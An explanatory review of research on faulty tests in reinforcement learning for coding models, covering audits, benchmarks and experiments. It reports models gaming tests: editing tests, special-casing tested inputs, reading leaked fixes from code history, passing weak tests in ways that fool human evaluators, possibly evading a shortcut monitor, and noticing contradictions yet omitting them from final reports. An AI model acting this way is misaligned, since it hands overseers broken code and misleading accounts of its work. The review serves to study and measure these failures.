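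Over several groups, 19 attempts at the pandas task would have passed without the wording check, and eight of them earned the reward. If no wrong fix passed, J, the reward rate for correct programs minus the rate for wrong ones, was 8/19, or 0.42. By the optimists' theory, the student should still improve, only more slowly. But within a group, rewarded attempts differed from equally good ones in their wording, so the student was also learning to reproduce a particular sentence, which J does not measure.

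To see how common this was, the researchers removed the suspect checks from 20 sometimes-solved tasks and ran the remaining tests on attempts that had received no reward. About 30% of these attempts now passed. More than half of the groups with differing rewards contained at least one of these newly passing attempts.

The audit can therefore detect errors that give no signal and errors that the student could copy, but it doesn't establish that the student did copy them. Establishing that would require checking, for instance, whether a student rewarded for the developers' wording later recited remembered text on other tasks.

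### Training on audited tasks

A simple way to avoid wasted groups is to drop every task that the model never solves. In this collection, this filter would remove 40% of the tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, but only 4% of the groups through which such tasks could influence the student.

Zhang and colleagues compared this filter with their audit by training Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks. The audited set had the same number of never-solved tasks as the original set and nearly the same average difficulty. It shared 314 tasks with the original set, and only 42 of its tasks had an amended issue, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of replacing faulty tasks. The filtered set was somewhat easier. Another set added new tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong fixes. The figures are percentages of new tasks solved with a single attempt, averaged over three runs:

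| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Students trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than students trained on the original tasks. Neither difference is convincing alone, because scores on the original tasks varied by about 2 points from run to run. However, each of the three runs on audited tasks had a higher average score across the two benchmarks than any of the three runs on the original tasks. If the audited and original tasks were equally good for training, this would happen by chance one time in twenty.

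The pass-rate filter showed no such gain. It helped slightly on one benchmark and hurt on the other. Without one bad run, its average would have been slightly better than that of the original tasks, but its students still scored well below those trained on audited tasks.

The table may understate the damage from faulty tests, because each result comes from the training step where the student scored best on a separate set of 100 tasks. On those tasks, students trained on the original set rose from 46.8% to 52.5% by step 30, then fell to 48.0% by step 80. Students trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. If faulty tests only slowed learning, as the optimists expect when J is positive, the first group shouldn't have lost most of its gain.

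The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the improvement. Students trained on audited tasks received fewer misleading rewards, but they also had never-solved tasks that they could learn to solve. Those tasks accounted for 6.9% of the groups whose rewards differed, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set.

Other teams have improved students by removing faulty tasks. The Qwen team trained one of its small models on tasks that its judge had approved. The model did better on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 21,099 tasks in three collections, of which 17,861 passed the usual check. A language model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes for these tasks, as well as correct fixes that differed from the developers', and ran both through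 the scoring used in training.

On 30.0% of the tasks, a wrong fix received the full reward, and on 17.6% a correct fix received none. Each task could be placed in only one of these groups, so neither figure is a full count. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the 7,500 tasks they kept, some with amended issues, and another on 7,500 tasks taken mostly from those they rejected. The first copy scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points of comparison, though with a single run each.

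These comparisons show that faulty tasks make worse training data, but not whether the students copied the errors, exploited them or merely wasted attempts on them.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Tests that accept wrong fixes, by contrast, appear at every level of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct fixes that the model wrote before training and that passed the tests on the audited tasks. They confirmed that 26.1% were wrong, and the two models couldn't agree that another 37.3% were correct. The confirmed share ranged from 19% to 36% across difficulty levels, so a pass-rate filter would be of little use against these errors.

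In an extreme example from Arctic-SWE, an issue reported that a function for inverting images failed on black-and-white ones. The only test that decided the reward called the function without checking the result, so a fix that returned the image unchanged passed.

For the last row of the table, Zhang and colleagues turned their fault-revealing scripts into 493 new tests, which covered 143 of the 512 tasks. In a sample of fixes that passed during training, the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong ones. Half of the wrong fixes were for tasks that had no new tests.

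On the tasks with new tests, the share of attempts that earned a reward fell by about 13 percentage points. To find out whether the student had changed, the researchers ran the new tests on fixes by students trained without them. The share that earned a reward fell by about as much. The student trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 points more often in one run and 1.8 in another, so it had hardly learned to avoid the faults they caught.

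One reason may be that each task came up only two or three times. A test that catches a fault in one function gives the student little chance to learn a general lesson.

The new tests also made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores, which were 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. But those scores couldn't show whether the student wrote fewer wrong fixes, because the benchmarks' own tests accept wrong fixes too. Suppose two students both pass 60% of the tasks, but a quarter of the first student's passing fixes are wrong and only a tenth of the second's are. The first has then solved 45% of the tasks and the second 54%.

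Without the new tests, about 19% of the fixes that passed would have failed the new tests, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. The student evidently didn't learn to exploit the gaps in its tests within 80 steps. This agrees with the earlier MBPP experiment, in which weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected but didn't make them more common.

Arctic-SWE reports a clearer benefit from stronger tests. Liu and colleagues took 4,889 tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong fix, and had a language model strengthen the tests using the developers' fix as a reference. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with the old tests and another with the new ones. The copy trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Each result comes from a single run, but other runs in the study with the same settings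 differed by only about 2 points.

The difference between the two studies may arise because every task in Arctic-SWE's comparison had tests known to be loose, whereas Zhang and colleagues added tests to just over a quarter of theirs. A benchmark can reveal the harm from loose training tests if its own tests catch some of the wrong fixes that the training tests accept, but not wrong fixes that both accept. Liu and colleagues also didn't identify which shortcuts their student had learned.

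Rewards during training cannot replace such a benchmark. In Arctic-SWE, the copy trained with the old tests had solved 40.9% of its training tasks in all eight attempts by step 250, compared with 29.0% for the copy trained with stronger tests. The copy with stronger tests was nevertheless the better programmer. In the SWE-Gym study, students trained on the filtered set earned the highest rewards. A trainer who chose tests by how well the student did on them would tend to choose loose tests.

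### When the student learns to satisfy the tests

An older experiment shows how quickly a student can learn to pass weak tests without getting better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied people with limited time as the weak evaluators. In a pilot, people judging a program wrote 2.4 tests for it on average, all with simple inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem in APPS, a set of hard programming problems with about 34 tests each.

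Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could write their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after training, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. On problems the model got wrong both times, they approved 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after.

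The evaluators spent slightly more time on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test. After training, the model had learned what simple tests tend to check, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the evaluator wrote them after training ended.

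Its wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. The harder-to-read code was probably a by-product of training, although the paper's title suggests that the model learned to mislead people. The reward in the programming experiment came only from running two tests, so nothing in the training favoured unreadable code for its effect on a reader.

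When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the model improved and misled the evaluators far less often. Comparing the two rewards can reveal exploitation and trace it to the weak reward. It can't reveal copying, because both tests had the right expected outputs, so there was no mistake to copy.

This result is worse than those from MBPP and SWE-Gym, where wrong programs stayed about as common as before. Choosing the two easiest tests of a hard problem probably let wrong programs pass much more often. That is a discouraging sign for training on weak supervisors' tests, which are also likely to be easy.

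Some exploits don't depend on any particular test. In the projects that Liu and colleagues used, the stored history of the code sometimes included the developers' later fix. Liu's team normally removed it, but left it in for one run with a nine-billion-parameter student. The share of attempts that looked beyond the task's starting point in that history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This trick works on nearly every task, like the planted words in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

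The Qwen team measured a wider range of such behaviour, including looking up published fixes and interfering with the tests. They trained one copy of a model with tests alone and another with a monitor that reviewed each attempt and penalised known shortcuts. They also updated its list of shortcuts as new ones appeared. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Share of attempts | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
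|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the last row would have chosen the worse student. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of legitimate successes fell sharply late in training. *The Verification Horizon* can therefore detect exploitation, but only the kinds that the monitor recognises. Because the monitor also supplied the penalty, the second student may partly have learned to use shortcuts that the monitor missed. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because successes without a detected shortcut rose by 20 points.

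### Tests that contradict the task

When a model's program passes a bad test, it is often hard to tell whether the model misunderstood the task or deliberately exploited a loophole. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reduced this ambiguity by changing the tests of existing benchmarks until they contradicted the task. Some versions change one expected output, while others add a second test that requires a different result from the same input. The model was told to follow the task description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so it could pass every test only by violating its instructions.

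GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the software-repair tasks whose tests had one changed output, but only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of change. It passed 54% of the software-repair tasks with contradictory tests. The methods included editing the tests and treating the tested inputs as special cases.

Small changes to the setting greatly affected how often models exploited the tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 exploited them 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the repair tasks, giving it a way to report a faulty task and stop reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated exploitation, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

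In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used the same idea with current models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. In 120 attempts each, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never exploited the contradiction. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 86% of the time, Qwen3.7-Plus 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%.

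In their written reasoning, these three models identified the conflict in 95% of cases, but their final reports clearly mentioned it in only 27%. A supervisor who read just the reports would usually have missed it.

The higher rates don't show that models have become more inclined to exploit tests since GPT-5, because Ozer and Nti's instructions resemble the loose ones in ImpossibleBench, which produced high rates then too. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the description takes priority over the tests, the models never exploited the tests in 280 attempts, which included attempts by two further models. Much of the exploitation may therefore have been a choice between conflicting instructions.

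Both studies can show whether finished models exploit tests, but not whether a particular kind of training caused it. They do suggest a problem for training a student on a weak supervisor's tests. An instruction to follow the description over the tests works when the model isn't rewarded for passing them. In training, whenever a test was mistaken, a student would get no reward for obeying the instruction and full reward for ignoring it and passing the test.
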